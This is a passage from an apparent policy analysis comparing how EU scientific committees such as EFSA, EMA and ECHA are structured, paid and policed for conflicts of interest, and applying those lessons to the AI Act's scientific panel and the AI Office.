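Defenders of EFSA can accept most of this and still want a separate agency. In *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, former EFSA scientific adviser Deluyker (2017) makes this case. He does not claim that EFSA's science is free of outside influence, since EU law often specifies which studies a company must submit and someone has to choose the question for each assessment. In his view, the independence of the advice depends on the experts, on how the question, data and methods are chosen, and on how the agency communicates the result.

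EFSA settles recurring questions of judgement in advance. Its Scientific Committee writes guidance on questions such as how to weigh conflicting studies, and the panels apply it to each new file. For example, when toxicologists extrapolate from rats to people, they divide the dose that was harmless to the animals by a safety factor, commonly 100. The number reflects a judgement about how cautious to be, but because EFSA uses it whether or not a product is well liked, nobody can easily adjust it to get a particular result.

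The critics also want such assumptions to be explicit, so the remaining disagreement is largely about who should set them. EFSA leaves much of this to scientists. Millstone and van Zwanenberg argue that politicians should set the assumptions openly before the scientists start, because politicians have to answer for the consequences. James and colleagues had a similar idea when they wrote that the secretariat should respect any "risk assessment policy" the Commission laid down. But this power would also let a government choose assumptions that produce the answer it wants. The glyphosate assessments, in which two expert bodies disagreed about cancer, test both positions.

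### The EU's several models

The EU never applied EFSA's strict separation of assessment from decision everywhere. When the Commission moved its committees to DG XXIV in 1997, it left out the one for medicines. That committee, now called the CHMP, estimates a medicine's risks and also judges whether the benefits outweigh them. For example, it may have to decide whether a cancer drug that causes heart failure in one patient in 50 but adds a year to the lives of the others deserves approval. EFSA would normally leave that kind of judgement to the Commission.

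One practical reason for the difference is that the patient who bears the risk of a medicine usually also gets the benefit, so doctors can weigh the two for the same person. With a pesticide, the farmer benefits while neighbours and consumers bear much of the risk, which makes the trade-off a political question. ECHA faces such trade-offs too, but its RAC assesses the risks and a separate committee, SEAC, assesses the economics.

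EFSA took over the scientific committees for food, animal feed and plants, but the Commission kept those for cosmetics, medical devices and environmental toxicity. After several reorganisations, these are now two bodies. The Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS) assesses ingredients in cosmetics and other consumer products. The Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks (SCHEER) covers subjects such as water pollutants, electromagnetic fields and e-cigarettes. The Commission appoints outside scientists as members of both committees, and its health department runs the secretariat.

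The separation is therefore weaker than at EFSA, but it still exists for many files. When the SCCS assesses a hair dye, the health department supports the scientists, while the department for industry requests the opinion and drafts any ban. This resembles the 1997 arrangement, which kept the advisers inside the Commission but away from the officials responsible for the product. The separation doesn't hold for every subject. SCHEER's 2021 opinion on e-cigarettes went to the health department, which is also responsible for EU tobacco law.

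### The AI panel inside the Commission

The AI panel is closer to the decision-maker than any of these bodies normally is. The AI Office enforces the rules on which the panel advises and also helps run the panel's secretariat, whose duties include identifying and managing the experts' conflicts of interest. Officials who may have to act on the panel's advice can therefore influence who works on it.

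This closeness has advantages. James and colleagues wanted the scientists out of the Commission's departments, but they also thought that good advice depended on close contact with officials "from the beginning of the process", when the question is defined. They admitted that a pure separation was often hard to achieve. Their complaint that the committees knew nothing about how controls worked applies even more strongly to AI. Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on the filters and monitoring around it, and the AI Office can require developers to describe these. Experts in a distant agency might receive the same information months later, after the developer had replaced the model.

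The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that a regulator can assess risks and act on them without losing the public's trust. It has separate teams for the two tasks, and its senior officials told James and colleagues that keeping both in one agency was crucial to its reputation. They also credited its openness, which was far greater than anything in the EU at the time.

FDA officials agree with a company beforehand which studies a product needs, and James and colleagues thought that the officials could then feel obliged to approve a product that passed them. The AI Office is in a similar position because it oversaw the drafting of a code of practice on how developers should test and secure their most capable models. If the panel later suspects that a model is dangerous even though its developer followed the code, the Office would have to consider whether the code it helped to produce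 is inadequate.

The AI Office may also have a conflict more like that of the old agriculture department. It belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, whose tasks include helping European AI companies to grow. The Commission set up the Office in 2024 with units for innovation and for excellence in AI, as well as units for safety and compliance. Officials who want Europe to have a successful AI industry may not welcome a warning about one of its few leading developers. The parallel is limited, because the largest developers are American and DG CONNECT does not manage a market for their products as DG VI did for beef. Officials could even face pressure to be strict with foreign companies and lenient with European ones.

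Other failings of the BSE committees would be much harder to repeat. No EU or EEA country may have more than three nationals among the AI panel's 60 members, or 5%, whereas Britain had 55% of the Scientific Veterinary Committee. Nationals of other countries, such as the United States, are exempt from this cap but can together hold at most a fifth of the seats. The experts were recruited through an open call, and the secretariat must publish their declarations of interest. They can also start work on an alert without a request from an official. These rules address the problems of membership and secrecy that Parliament criticised in 1997, but the panel is still tied to a department with a stake in the outcome.

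The European Commission's rules for the panel address a smaller version of this problem. If the Commission appoints a panel member to test a model, it must consider whether that could make the member less impartial in their existing panel work. If so, another member takes over that work. The secretariat has no equivalent rule. An AI Office official may help to investigate a model and also support the experts preparing an alert about it.

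The Joint Research Centre could help reduce the conflict, because it supplies science to the Commission and does not enforce the AI Act. It runs the secretariat jointly with the AI Office, under rules that do not specify who does what. If the centre's staff handled conflicts of interest and supported members working on alerts, the panel would have something like the protection the food committees gained in 1997. If the AI Office handles both tasks and the centre only supplies technical help, the panel will have less protection from the department it advises than those committees had.

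## Staffing, pay and workload in figures

Scientific advice takes many days of skilled work, which the older EU committees fund in three ways. EFSA pays its outside experts directly. EMA charges companies fees and passes part of the money to the national authorities that assess medicines. ECHA leaves most of the cost to its committee members' employers. On the AI panel, the Commission pays at most three members for each task, and apparently pays nobody for alerts the panel starts itself.

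### What EFSA pays its experts

EFSA's eleven panels and its Scientific Committee have between 127 and 237 members in total, based on the sizes EFSA gives. The panels adopt the opinions, but working groups usually collect the evidence and write the drafts. Panel members often chair or join these groups, and specialists from outside the panels can contribute.

Under EFSA's *Experts' compensation guide* (2023), members of panels and working groups receive €150 for each full hour of a meeting, online or in person, up to €900 a day. Chairs receive €225 an hour, up to €1,350 a day. The rapporteur normally gets a further €900 for each opinion. EFSA issued a new edition of the guide in January 2026, so the rates may have changed.

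The hourly fee also covers preparation, so experts earn less than the fee for each hour they work. EFSA tells candidates to expect about as many hours of preparation as of meetings. An expert who prepares for six hours and attends a six-hour meeting therefore earns €75 per hour of work. For an eight-hour meeting with eight hours of preparation, the daily limit reduces this to about €56.

EFSA expects members to spend 10 to 20 days a year on plenary meetings and to attend up to 20 working-group meetings. If each working-group meeting lasts a day and preparation takes additional time, the busiest members work 80 days a year for EFSA. They would earn at most €36,000, excluding the extra fees for chairs and rapporteurs.

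EFSA contracts individual scientific advisers for smaller tasks, which are checking whether a company's dossier is complete, extracting data from studies or reviewing the literature. It pays them a fixed €360 a day and no more than €140,000 over five years, according to EFSA (2026). That limit allows about 389 days of work, or 78 a year. The advisers do not sit on panels, and EFSA chooses them from a list of applicants who met its criteria.

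Pesticides are again a special case, because national authorities draft the assessments and send experts to discuss them. The guide's rule on hourly fees covers panel members, working-group members and specialists who attend in a private capacity, but does not mention government experts. EFSA pays for their travel, and gives them a daily allowance if their own institution does not. Much of the cost of pesticide work therefore probably falls on national budgets and does not appear in EFSA's spending on experts.

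### Medicines and chemicals

The people who assess new medicines for EMA mostly do so as part of their regular jobs at national medicines authorities, which pay their salaries. Under Regulation 2024/568, which has applied since January 2025, the company applying for approval pays EMA a fee, and EMA pays the authorities a set amount for the assessment. EMA also has rules for reimbursing delegates who travel to its meetings.

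An authority that assesses many medicines can use the fees companies pay to hire more assessors, so its capacity can grow with the number of applications. Critics see the dependence on these fees as a threat to independence, but the arrangement means that assessors do not have to evaluate medicines at weekends. The AI panel would find it hard to copy this funding model, because companies do not apply for alerts and few would willingly pay for them.

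ECHA's committees are in between. Article 87 of REACH provides for a fee when a committee member acts as rapporteur, which ECHA pays to the member or the member's employer under a written contract. The other members must also read the file and discuss it, and their employers cover most of the cost of that work through their salaries. A small national authority may therefore lose a toxicologist for several weeks a year to files it did not choose.

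### Recruitment and overload

EFSA adopted its present pay scale in response to a shortage of experts. Its managers described the problem in December 2019 in *Management Board decision concerning the establishment and operations of the Scientific Committee*, a note asking the board to approve higher pay. At the time, EFSA paid €385 for a day's meeting and nothing for preparation, and it had not raised the rate since 2010. Some experts worked up to 50 days a year for EFSA in their free time or annual leave. Fewer scientists were applying to join the panels, and their employers had become less willing to release them.

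EFSA surveyed the institutions that employed its panel members in 2016. They worried most about the time that panel membership took, because other work went undone and EFSA's payments did not cover the cost of replacing the lost work. Above all, they wanted proper compensation for their employees' time.

The managers had an obvious reason to stress the shortage, and their note gives no figure for the applicants EFSA had lost. The employers' complaints are better evidence because they show why a scientist who wants to serve might not be able to. The EU legislature had also accepted that there was a problem. In the 2019 regulation that lengthened panel members' terms, it called for "proper financial compensation" and warned that EFSA might struggle to maintain its expertise in the long run.

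The managers proposed to pay experts €450 for each meeting day and another €450 for a day of preparation, raising the total from €385 to €900. They estimated the cost at €4.8 million a year, which at €450 a day pays for about 10,700 days, or roughly the working year of 48 full-time scientists. This is a modest amount of labour for a system that covers subjects from food additives to animal diseases, although it excludes EFSA's own staff and experts' unpaid hours.

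According to the note, EFSA had also never formally assessed how well its experts performed. The managers thought the pay was too low for the work and feared that assessment would drive experts away. They expected higher pay to give EFSA "the legitimacy" to start assessing them. Low pay may therefore also make it hard for an agency to remove experts who do not read the papers.

The daily limit of €900 in the 2023 guide equals the amount the managers proposed for 2020. Unless the 2026 edition raised it, inflation has since reduced the real value of the increase.

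The proposal to restrict PFAS has already taken RAC and SEAC more than twice as long as a typical restriction, the clearest sign of strain at ECHA. The delay does not prove that the committees were understaffed, since even a much larger committee would have needed data on alternatives for each of the many uses. But the members also had other files to assess, and each extra month required their employers to release them for longer.

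In July 2025 the Commission proposed a separate founding regulation for ECHA to strengthen the agency's governance and finances. Parliament and the Council had to approve it before it could change how the committees work.

The reform of EU medicines law could raise or lower EMA's workload from 2028. EMA will have three fewer scientific committees, so national authorities will have fewer seats to fill and fewer meetings to attend. But the specialised work of those committees, on subjects such as medicines for children and rare diseases, will remain, and much of it will presumably fall to the CHMP and its working parties. EMA will also have 30 fewer days (14% less time) for each assessment, so the authorities will need more people working on each file at once if assessments are to stay as thorough.

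### Who gets paid on the AI panel

Like EFSA's panel members, the AI panel's members are mostly academics with other jobs, but the Commission pays them on much narrower terms. Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation limits fees to the rapporteur and the two contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested, so the Commission pays at most three of the 60 members for any task.

The other 57 receive travel expenses, and subsistence if the secretariat thinks it appropriate, as long as the Commission's budget for this lasts. Yet the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for people prepared to attend meetings "systematically", help with preparatory work and comment on drafts. EFSA would pay a panel member for all of this work. Earlier Commission rules for its committees on consumer safety and environmental health also entitled members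 to a fee for taking part in meetings.

Neither the Regulation nor the call sets a daily rate for the AI panel. The Regulation refers to the rules in force at the Commission, in particular an article of the EU's Financial Regulation on paid outside experts. EFSA pays its individual advisers €360 a day under the current version of that article. The European Commission pays €450 a day to experts who evaluate or monitor projects in its funding programmes, and the note to EFSA's board gives €450 as the Commission's ceiling for special allowances to experts. The AI panel's rate therefore seems likely to be about €450.

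Articles 7 and 9 together appear to leave members unpaid for alerts they start themselves. A recital to the Regulation supports this reading, since it provides for adequate pay only when tasks are carried out "upon request of the AI Office". The Office could presumably avoid this by requesting work that a member has already begun. But members' pay would then depend on the body that has to act on the alert, and that body might be embarrassed if its own staff had missed the danger.

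There is a reasonable case for the rule. If members were paid for starting alerts, some might start weak ones, and the Commission could not predict the cost. Unpaid members are also harder to accuse of raising alarms for money.

The main drawback is that the rule favours members whose employers give them time to prepare alerts. A researcher at an organisation that works on AI risk may be able to prepare one during office hours, while a university lecturer with a full teaching load would have to do it in the evenings. The alerts that reach a vote could then reflect the priorities of a few employers rather than the panel's.

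Paying all 60 panel members for meetings would not cost much. The panel first met in the summer of 2026 and held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That timing suggests about four meetings a year. If each meeting took a day and needed a day's preparation, the members would together spend 480 days a year on them. At €450 a day, the fees would come to €216,000.

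### The cost of one opinion

A rough estimate shows how much unpaid work the AI panel's terms could involve. Suppose EFSA sets up a working group of eight experts for an opinion on a food additive, and the group holds eight six-hour meetings. The full 16-member panel then spends half a day discussing the draft. Everyone spends as much time preparing as meeting, as EFSA advises. The size of the working group and the number of meetings are assumptions, and 16 is the midpoint of EFSA's range for a panel.

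The working group would spend 64 days in meetings and 64 preparing for them. The panel would add 16 days, for a total of 144. At the 2023 rates, EFSA would pay €64,800 in ordinary fees and about €4,700 in supplements for the chairs and the rapporteur.

Suppose the AI panel does equally demanding work on a general-purpose model, at the assumed rate of €450 a day. The rapporteur and two contributors do all 128 days of drafting. The other 57 members each spend half a day reading the draft and half a day discussing it.

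| | Paid days | Unpaid days | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA panel opinion | 144 | 0 | About €69,500 |
| AI panel, task requested by the AI Office | 128 | 57 | €57,600 |
| AI panel, alert on its own initiative | 0 | 185 | €0 |

The AI panel needs more days in total because it has more members to read the draft. Even when the AI Office pays, the three drafters would each have to spend about 43 days on the work, compared with 16 for each member of EFSA's working group. Few professors could take two months away from teaching and research at short notice, and an alert about a newly released model might be urgent. More members could share the drafting, but the Commission would still pay only three of them.

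The result depends heavily on the number of meetings. If EFSA's working group met 20 times, the opinion would take 336 days and cost about €161,000 in fees. The estimate excludes travel and the work of EFSA's staff, who support the experts throughout. The AI panel's secretariat could similarly take over part of the drafters' work.

An alert may take much less work than an EFSA opinion, because the panel only has to show reason to suspect a risk. A security researcher who already studies a model might document a serious flaw in a week, and the lack of pay would then hardly matter. It would matter more for risks that develop slowly, such as a model gradually making it easier to design a pathogen, because the panel would need to compare many tests and consult biologists.

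The number of paid days is also a poor measure of an opinion's quality. The committee that advised the Commission on BSE had the wrong mix of members and the wrong department running it, and higher fees would not have fixed either problem. An expert can spend 40 days on a file and still miss the one study that matters. Pay and workload are more useful for predicting who will agree to serve, how long an opinion will take and which tasks the members will put off.

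### The AI Office's own staff

The panel's members have so little paid time that they will depend heavily on the officials who support them. The AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before it began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. More than 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

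Other counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit's staff at 36 at the end of July. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit at once, its staff would have roughly doubled. But at the end of September the New York Times still put it at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new staff may have gone to other units or not yet started, or the two reports may have counted some of the same people.

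None of these totals shows how many officials work for the panel's secretariat. The safety unit's staff must examine the largest developers' safety documents, test models and investigate suspected breaches. If they also handle the panel's requests for documents and its alerts, each with a two-week deadline, a single difficult alert could occupy a good part of the unit.

Outside assessments of the Office's resources are mostly critical. The New York Times article, which drew on more than 20 interviews, found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. The think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit. The number of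 people needed depends on how many models the Office decides to examine closely, so the recommendation reflects a view of how ambitious the Office should be as much as an estimate of its workload.

Funding more posts would not necessarily fill them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had yet to find a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The Office was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over $1 million a year. A $1 million salary is about $4,500 per working day, roughly ten times what the AI panel's rapporteurs are likely to receive.

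The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to the adviser's post, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). His appointment suggests that the Office can attract senior academics even though it cannot match company pay. The panel also filled all 60 of its seats, on terms that offer most members no fee.

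Filling the AI panel's seats was probably easier than keeping its members will be. A new panel offers prestige and some influence over a law that matters to its members' field, and the call did not say how many days a year the work would take. EFSA attracted enough scientists for years before applications fell and employers began to object. A better test for the AI panel will come in 2028, when the first 24-month terms end and members who know the workload decide whether to apply again.

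## Audits and counts of conflicts of interest

Most experts on EU scientific committees have another employer, and some receive money from the companies whose products they assess. The agencies therefore ask each expert for a declaration of interests, a public statement of the jobs, funding and shareholdings that could bias their advice. Auditors checked how the agencies handle these declarations, and campaigners used them to count the experts with ties to industry. Neither tested whether a tie had changed the conclusion of any opinion.

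### The cases behind the reforms

The best-known scandals involved managers and officials, not members of the scientific committees. Diána Banáti, a Hungarian food scientist, chaired EFSA's Management Board, which appoints the panels but does not write opinions. She also sat on the board of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body funded by food, chemical and pesticide companies. She gave up the ILSI post in 2010 after criticism, and in May 2012 she left EFSA to run ILSI's European branch. EFSA then asked its experts to leave their ILSI positions if they wanted to keep working with the agency, according to *Recruitment Errors* (2017), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

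Suzy Renckens led EFSA's unit for genetically modified organisms until 2008, when she took a job at Syngenta, a company that develops genetically modified crops. The case reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies. In draft recommendations of December 2011, the Ombudsman said EFSA had not followed its own procedures or examined the conflict of interest thoroughly enough, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012). The Ombudsman also wanted EFSA to make clear that staff may already have a conflict while negotiating such a job.

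Thomas Lönngren stepped down as EMA's executive director at the end of 2010 and set up as a consultant to pharmaceutical companies. EMA's board at first raised no objection, then restricted his work in March 2011 after campaigners and members of the European Parliament protested.

Parliament votes every year on whether to approve each agency's accounts, which gives it a way to show displeasure. In 2012 it postponed its approval of the 2010 accounts of both EFSA and EMA, partly because it was dissatisfied with how they handled conflicts of interest. It had already asked the Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, to examine how the agencies dealt with such conflicts.

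### What the auditors found

The auditors chose EFSA, EMA, ECHA and the aviation safety agency, EASA, because their decisions affect people's health and safety. They read policies, minutes, declarations and personnel files, and met managers and staff. The EU had no conflict-of-interest rules common to all its agencies, so the auditors also assessed the four against OECD guidelines. They did not judge whether particular experts were biased. Their fieldwork ended in October 2011, so the findings do not cover later reforms.

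In 2012, the European Court of Auditors concluded that none of the four EU agencies it examined managed conflicts of interest adequately. EMA and EFSA had the most developed policies, and ECHA's were less precise. EASA, the aviation safety agency, had no policy covering the whole agency.

EMA had the clearest criteria, a matrix that linked each type of interest to a restriction on the expert's work. But it had wrongly given the lowest risk level to two experts who used to work for pharmaceutical companies. The matrix also allowed a committee member to lead the assessment of a medicine while receiving a grant from the company that made it, and it set no restriction for an expert whose spouse had a large shareholding in a pharmaceutical company. EMA did not apply its policy to the staff of the national authorities that assess medicines for it, and it did not check those authorities' own policies.

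EMA also could not choose or remove the members of its committees. The Commission appointed one member before EMA had evaluated his declaration of interests, which listed interests that should have disqualified him. In what may be the same case, a member whom EMA had found unfit to serve kept attending meetings, and the Commission reappointed him for three years. His updated declaration omitted the interests in question and did not match his published CV.

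EFSA screened candidates before appointing them, but without clear criteria. Most members of one of its scientific bodies had publicly supported a concept they were analysing for EFSA. Two experts advised a private organisation on a concept while reviewing the same concept for EFSA. EFSA decided that neither case involved a conflict. EFSA was also inconsistent. After press criticism, two members of its Management Board gave up their positions in an organisation funded mainly by the food industry, apparently ILSI, but six EFSA experts kept their links with it.

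ECHA's worst failings concerned its staff. It kept their declarations of interest in sealed envelopes in their personnel files, and nobody had reviewed them. The auditors found that one senior official rented a flat to a company with many applications at ECHA, and that another had worked for a company whose applications his unit handled. A September 2011 policy required candidates for RAC and SEAC to declare their interests before ECHA's board appointed them, but it did not define which interests were incompatible with membership.

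The European Court of Auditors made eleven recommendations. The most important for scientific committees were to screen candidates before appointment, apply clear criteria, penalise experts who hide interests and publish the interests that members declare at meetings. The auditors also wanted rules on the jobs people take after leaving an agency. The rules at that time did not cover outside experts.

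This is strong evidence about procedures, because the auditors could read files that nobody outside the agencies had seen. It does not show how common the problems were, because about 3,800 experts worked for EMA and 1,200 for EFSA, and a few mishandled cases could be most of the failures or a small sample of them.

### Counting experts with industry ties

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Unhappy meal* (2013) was the campaigners' first attempt at a full count of conflicts of interest. It screened the declarations of all 209 members of EFSA's panels and Scientific Committee, and judged that 122 members (58%) had at least one conflict and that 460 of the 849 interests examined were conflicts. It did not check the declarations for omissions.

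The result depended heavily on which ties counted as conflicts. The campaigners counted a tie to any company in the fields that EFSA covers, whereas EFSA counted only ties that concerned the topic of the expert's own panel. The difference is clearest among the panels' 21 vice-chairs, of whom 14 (67%) had a conflict by the campaigners' standard. When the campaigners applied EFSA's narrower rules, they thought the agency should have rejected three (14%). EFSA replied that it had applied its rules correctly, which would mean that none should have been rejected.

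EFSA (2013) gave the example of a scientist on the animal welfare panel whose research on human nutrition has company funding. It saw no reason why this funding should impair the scientist's judgement of animal welfare. It also pointed out that it barred industry employees and full-time industry consultants from its panels.

EFSA's argument is strong if the company sells only nutrition products. It is weaker for a large food manufacturer, which may finance nutrition research and also need favourable opinions on additives and packaging. A scientist hoping for another grant might not want to annoy the company on any subject. One member of the food additives panel declared that a close relative worked in quality management at Nestlé. The declaration described the interest as unrelated to any single product, but the campaigners listed it as a conflict.

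*Recruitment Errors* repeated the exercise for 211 experts. This time the campaigners distinguished two kinds of financial tie over the previous five years. Experts had a direct tie if they owned shares in a regulated company, or if one had paid them or their research team, for instance through a consultancy contract or research grant. They had an indirect tie if they held a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from such companies. The numbers of experts below were calculated from the published percentages.

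| Definition of a tie | Experts (of 211) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or indirect | 97 | 46% |
| Indirect | 64 | 30.3% |
| Direct | 56 | 26.5% |
| Both direct and indirect | 23 | 10.9% |

A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that nearly half of EFSA's experts had financial ties to industry or that about a quarter did. The campaigners first said that more than 16% had both kinds of tie, then corrected the figure a few days later. Only the corrected figure is consistent with the other three.

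The count also depends on the 20% threshold. The campaigners chose it because most scientific societies rely on some private sponsorship, which made a threshold of zero unrealistic. The count included experts from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation that gets at least 35% of its money from the private sector. Some of them might not have been counted with a threshold of 50%. Serving as president or treasurer of a scientific society with industry sponsors counted as a tie, but ordinary membership did not.

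The share of experts with ties fell from 58% to 46% between the two counts, but this may overstate the improvement. Corporate Europe Observatory called its later method comparable but simpler. It also found more experts whose ties it could not assess, and suspected that some were declaring less. About half of the later panel members had served before, and EFSA was just as likely to reappoint those with a conflict in 2013 as those without one. The group took this as a sign that EFSA had ignored independence. EFSA could answer that it had considered these interests and found them irrelevant to the panels' topics.

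The counts are also of little use for judging decisions on individual pesticides, such as glyphosate, because the panels do not write those conclusions.

### What the agencies changed

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was the first to act. In its response to the audit, it reported that it now published every expert's declaration of interests along with the risk level it had assigned. It now also restricted experts whose household members held direct interests, and from April 2012 it had a procedure for dealing with experts who broke its trust. Specialists with strong industry ties could still serve as "expert witnesses", who supply information and answer questions but take no other part in the work.

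EFSA tightened its rules before renewing most of its panels in 2012, and it barred 85 experts as a result. But in 2013 a scientist could still finish a contract with an industry body and join a panel immediately. EFSA later introduced a two-year cooling-off period, during which past ties still count, but only if they relate to the panel's topic.

In June 2017 EFSA's board adopted a broader policy. Food Safety News' *More independence for the European Food Safety Authority* (2017) reports that the two-year period covered employment, consultancy, scientific advice and research funding. Experts also had to declare what proportion of their earnings came from each relevant organisation. The draft had left out research funding, which the campaigners had found to be the largest source of conflicts in 2013. The board restored it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence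 policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017).

For four years running, Parliament had asked EFSA to go further and apply a two-year cooling-off period to ties with any company whose products the agency assesses, whatever the panel's topic. Some MEPs criticised the new policy, while the chair of EFSA's board, Jaana Husu-Kallio, said it struck the right balance, according to Research Professional News' *Food regulator under fire for weak impartiality rules* (2017).

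Economisti Associati's *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence*, which EFSA commissioned and received in October 2023, describes how EFSA applied the policy. EFSA barred people who worked for or held financial investments in a company in any part of its remit. It judged most other interests against the topic of the panel or working group. Chairs and vice-chairs had a cooling-off period of five years instead of two.

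EFSA allowed experts to receive private research funding if it stayed below a 25% threshold. Its rules applied the threshold to all the relevant funding an expert managed, but on the declaration form experts had to declare each project separately. For example, a scientist might run one small project with 80% company funding and several large ones with public money, so that companies supply 10% of the total. This scientist would meet the threshold overall but exceed it on the small project. The evaluators asked EFSA to remove the inconsistency.

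The evaluators interviewed 37 people and received 256 valid survey responses. They judged the system robust and found that EFSA's reputation for independence had improved among the institutions and groups that deal with it, but public trust in the EU's food safety system as a whole had not risen.

The evaluators were less impressed by EFSA's search for undeclared interests. Campaign groups quoted in EUbusiness' *Conflicts of interest played down by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* said the Ombudsman had concluded in 2015 that EFSA was failing to make sure that academics declared everything relevant. By the time of the evaluation, EFSA checked a sample of declarations twice a year, but only against documents such as the expert's own CV. These checks found six serious omissions between 2018 and 2022. An expert who left a consultancy out of both the declaration and the CV would have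 passed, so the low number is weak evidence that omissions were rare.

The rules also left out people who did similar work under other arrangements. National experts who helped draft a pesticide assessment had to declare their interests only if they attended EFSA's peer-review meetings. EFSA was paying national research bodies to do more of its scientific work, and its spending on outsourcing rose from €8–9 million in 2019 to nearly €35 million in 2022. The cooling-off period did not apply to the experts these bodies employed, even when they drafted a risk assessment.

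EFSA revised the policy in June 2024. The new version extends independence requirements to people at national partner organisations who do the same kind of work as EFSA's working groups, according to Feed Planet Magazine's *EFSA strengthens independence measures in updated policy*. It also lets the executive director scrutinise board members' declarations. Until then, including the 12 years after Banáti left, the board had dealt with its own members' conflicts.

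### Whether strict rules cost expertise

Every extra restriction excludes some people who know the subject well. If EFSA had rejected everyone with a tie in the campaigners' 2017 count, it would have had to replace 97 of its 211 experts. A rule against direct ties alone would have excluded 56. These are upper estimates of how many experts a two-year cooling-off period would have excluded, because the count covered five years and some experts might have given up a consultancy to keep their seat.

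The evaluators found that the 2017 policy had attracted some scientists by improving EFSA's reputation, but had excluded others through its cooling-off periods. Overall, EFSA found it increasingly difficult to recruit experts with the right knowledge, especially in fields where companies fund most of the research. It relied more often on "hearing experts", people whose ties keep them off a working group but who may give it information. The evaluators warned that judging every interest against EFSA's whole remit, as Parliament wanted, would severely limit EFSA's ability to find the experts it needs.

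Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. EFSA's staff and experts often worried about further restrictions, while outside groups were more open to them. In 2019, EFSA's managers had also reported a shortage of applicants, which they blamed on low pay and reluctant employers. Restrictions, pay or employers may each have deterred scientists from applying, and a count of qualified applicants before and after the new policy would be more convincing than interviews.

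EFSA can also grant a waiver when it finds no suitable expert without a conflicting interest. In 2022, it did so for about 0.2% of the declarations it screened. This figure may understate how often the rules left EFSA without a suitable expert, because the total includes many experts it had already accepted. EFSA screens people again whenever they declare a new interest or join another working group. The share of newly recruited experts who needed a waiver would be a better measure, and it might be much higher.

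Campaigners think EFSA could have both independence and expertise. They proposed that anyone, including industry scientists, could give evidence at a hearing, but only people without financial ties would discuss and write the opinion. They also suggested that EFSA compensate national institutes for their experts' time. This would probably work for most subjects. It is harder when the few people who understand a new technique all work with the companies that developed it, because an expert who only answers questions at a hearing may never see a mistake in the draft. The evaluators proposed a compromise in which hearing experts with weaker ties could comment in writing and join the discussion.

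EFSA used the equivalent of four full-time staff to safeguard independence in 2019 and about ten in 2022, although a faulty computer system accounted for some of the increase. It expected to need 6.5 from 2024. The evaluators recommended spending less effort on low-risk cases and more on controversial ones.

### The AI panel's rule

The AI panel's members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation bars them from working for a provider or having a contract with one during their term if this could affect their independence. The European Commission's (2025) call for applicants applied the ban from the day of the application and left out the condition about independence. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The condition also helps academics, because a university that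 releases its own language model might count as a provider under the AI Act, whose definition can include public bodies and free products.

The ban looks strict, but it covers fewer kinds of tie than EFSA's. The table compares it with EFSA's 2017 policy.

| Tie | EFSA panel member | AI panel member |
|---|---|---|
| Current job in industry | Barred | Barred |
| Job that ended recently | Barred for two years | Must declare if relevant; no fixed period |
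| Shares in a company | Barred | Must declare if relevant; no express ban |
| Company research funding | Limited, if related to the panel's topic | Must declare if relevant; barred if it involves a contract that could affect independence |
| Extra rule for the chair | Five-year cooling-off period | None |
| Job in industry after the term | No rule | No rule |

The largest difference concerns past employment. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, so a researcher could have left an AI company that week and still been eligible. At EFSA, the same person would have had to wait until September 2027. The Commission can take recent jobs into account when selecting members, because candidates must declare any interest, including those of close relatives, that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence. But the Regulation does not specify which past interests are acceptable. The auditors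 criticised EFSA and ECHA for leaving such questions to individual judgement.

Shares could matter even more. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and a former employee may hold them for years. An alert that leads to restrictions on a model could reduce the shares' value. The Regulation requires members to declare holdings that might compromise their independence but does not oblige them to sell.

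The European Commission publishes the biographies and declarations of all 60 members, most of them academics, in a single document. Its announcement of their appointment, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), lists industry among their fields of experience. The Commission therefore recruited them partly for their past work for companies, and that work is not evidence of bias.

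Anyone who counts the panel's ties will have to decide what qualifies as a tie, as EFSA's critics did. If a tie means a current job at an AI company, the number should be zero, because the rules forbid such jobs. A wider definition might include an academic whose university receives a company grant, or a researcher at a nonprofit that tests models under contract with their developers. The ban does not cover either case, because it applies to contracts with the expert and these are with the employer. EFSA's evaluators considered asking academics about their employers' private funding but thought the risk low and the paperwork excessive. The risk may be higher at a small nonprofit, where one developer's contract could pay several salaries.

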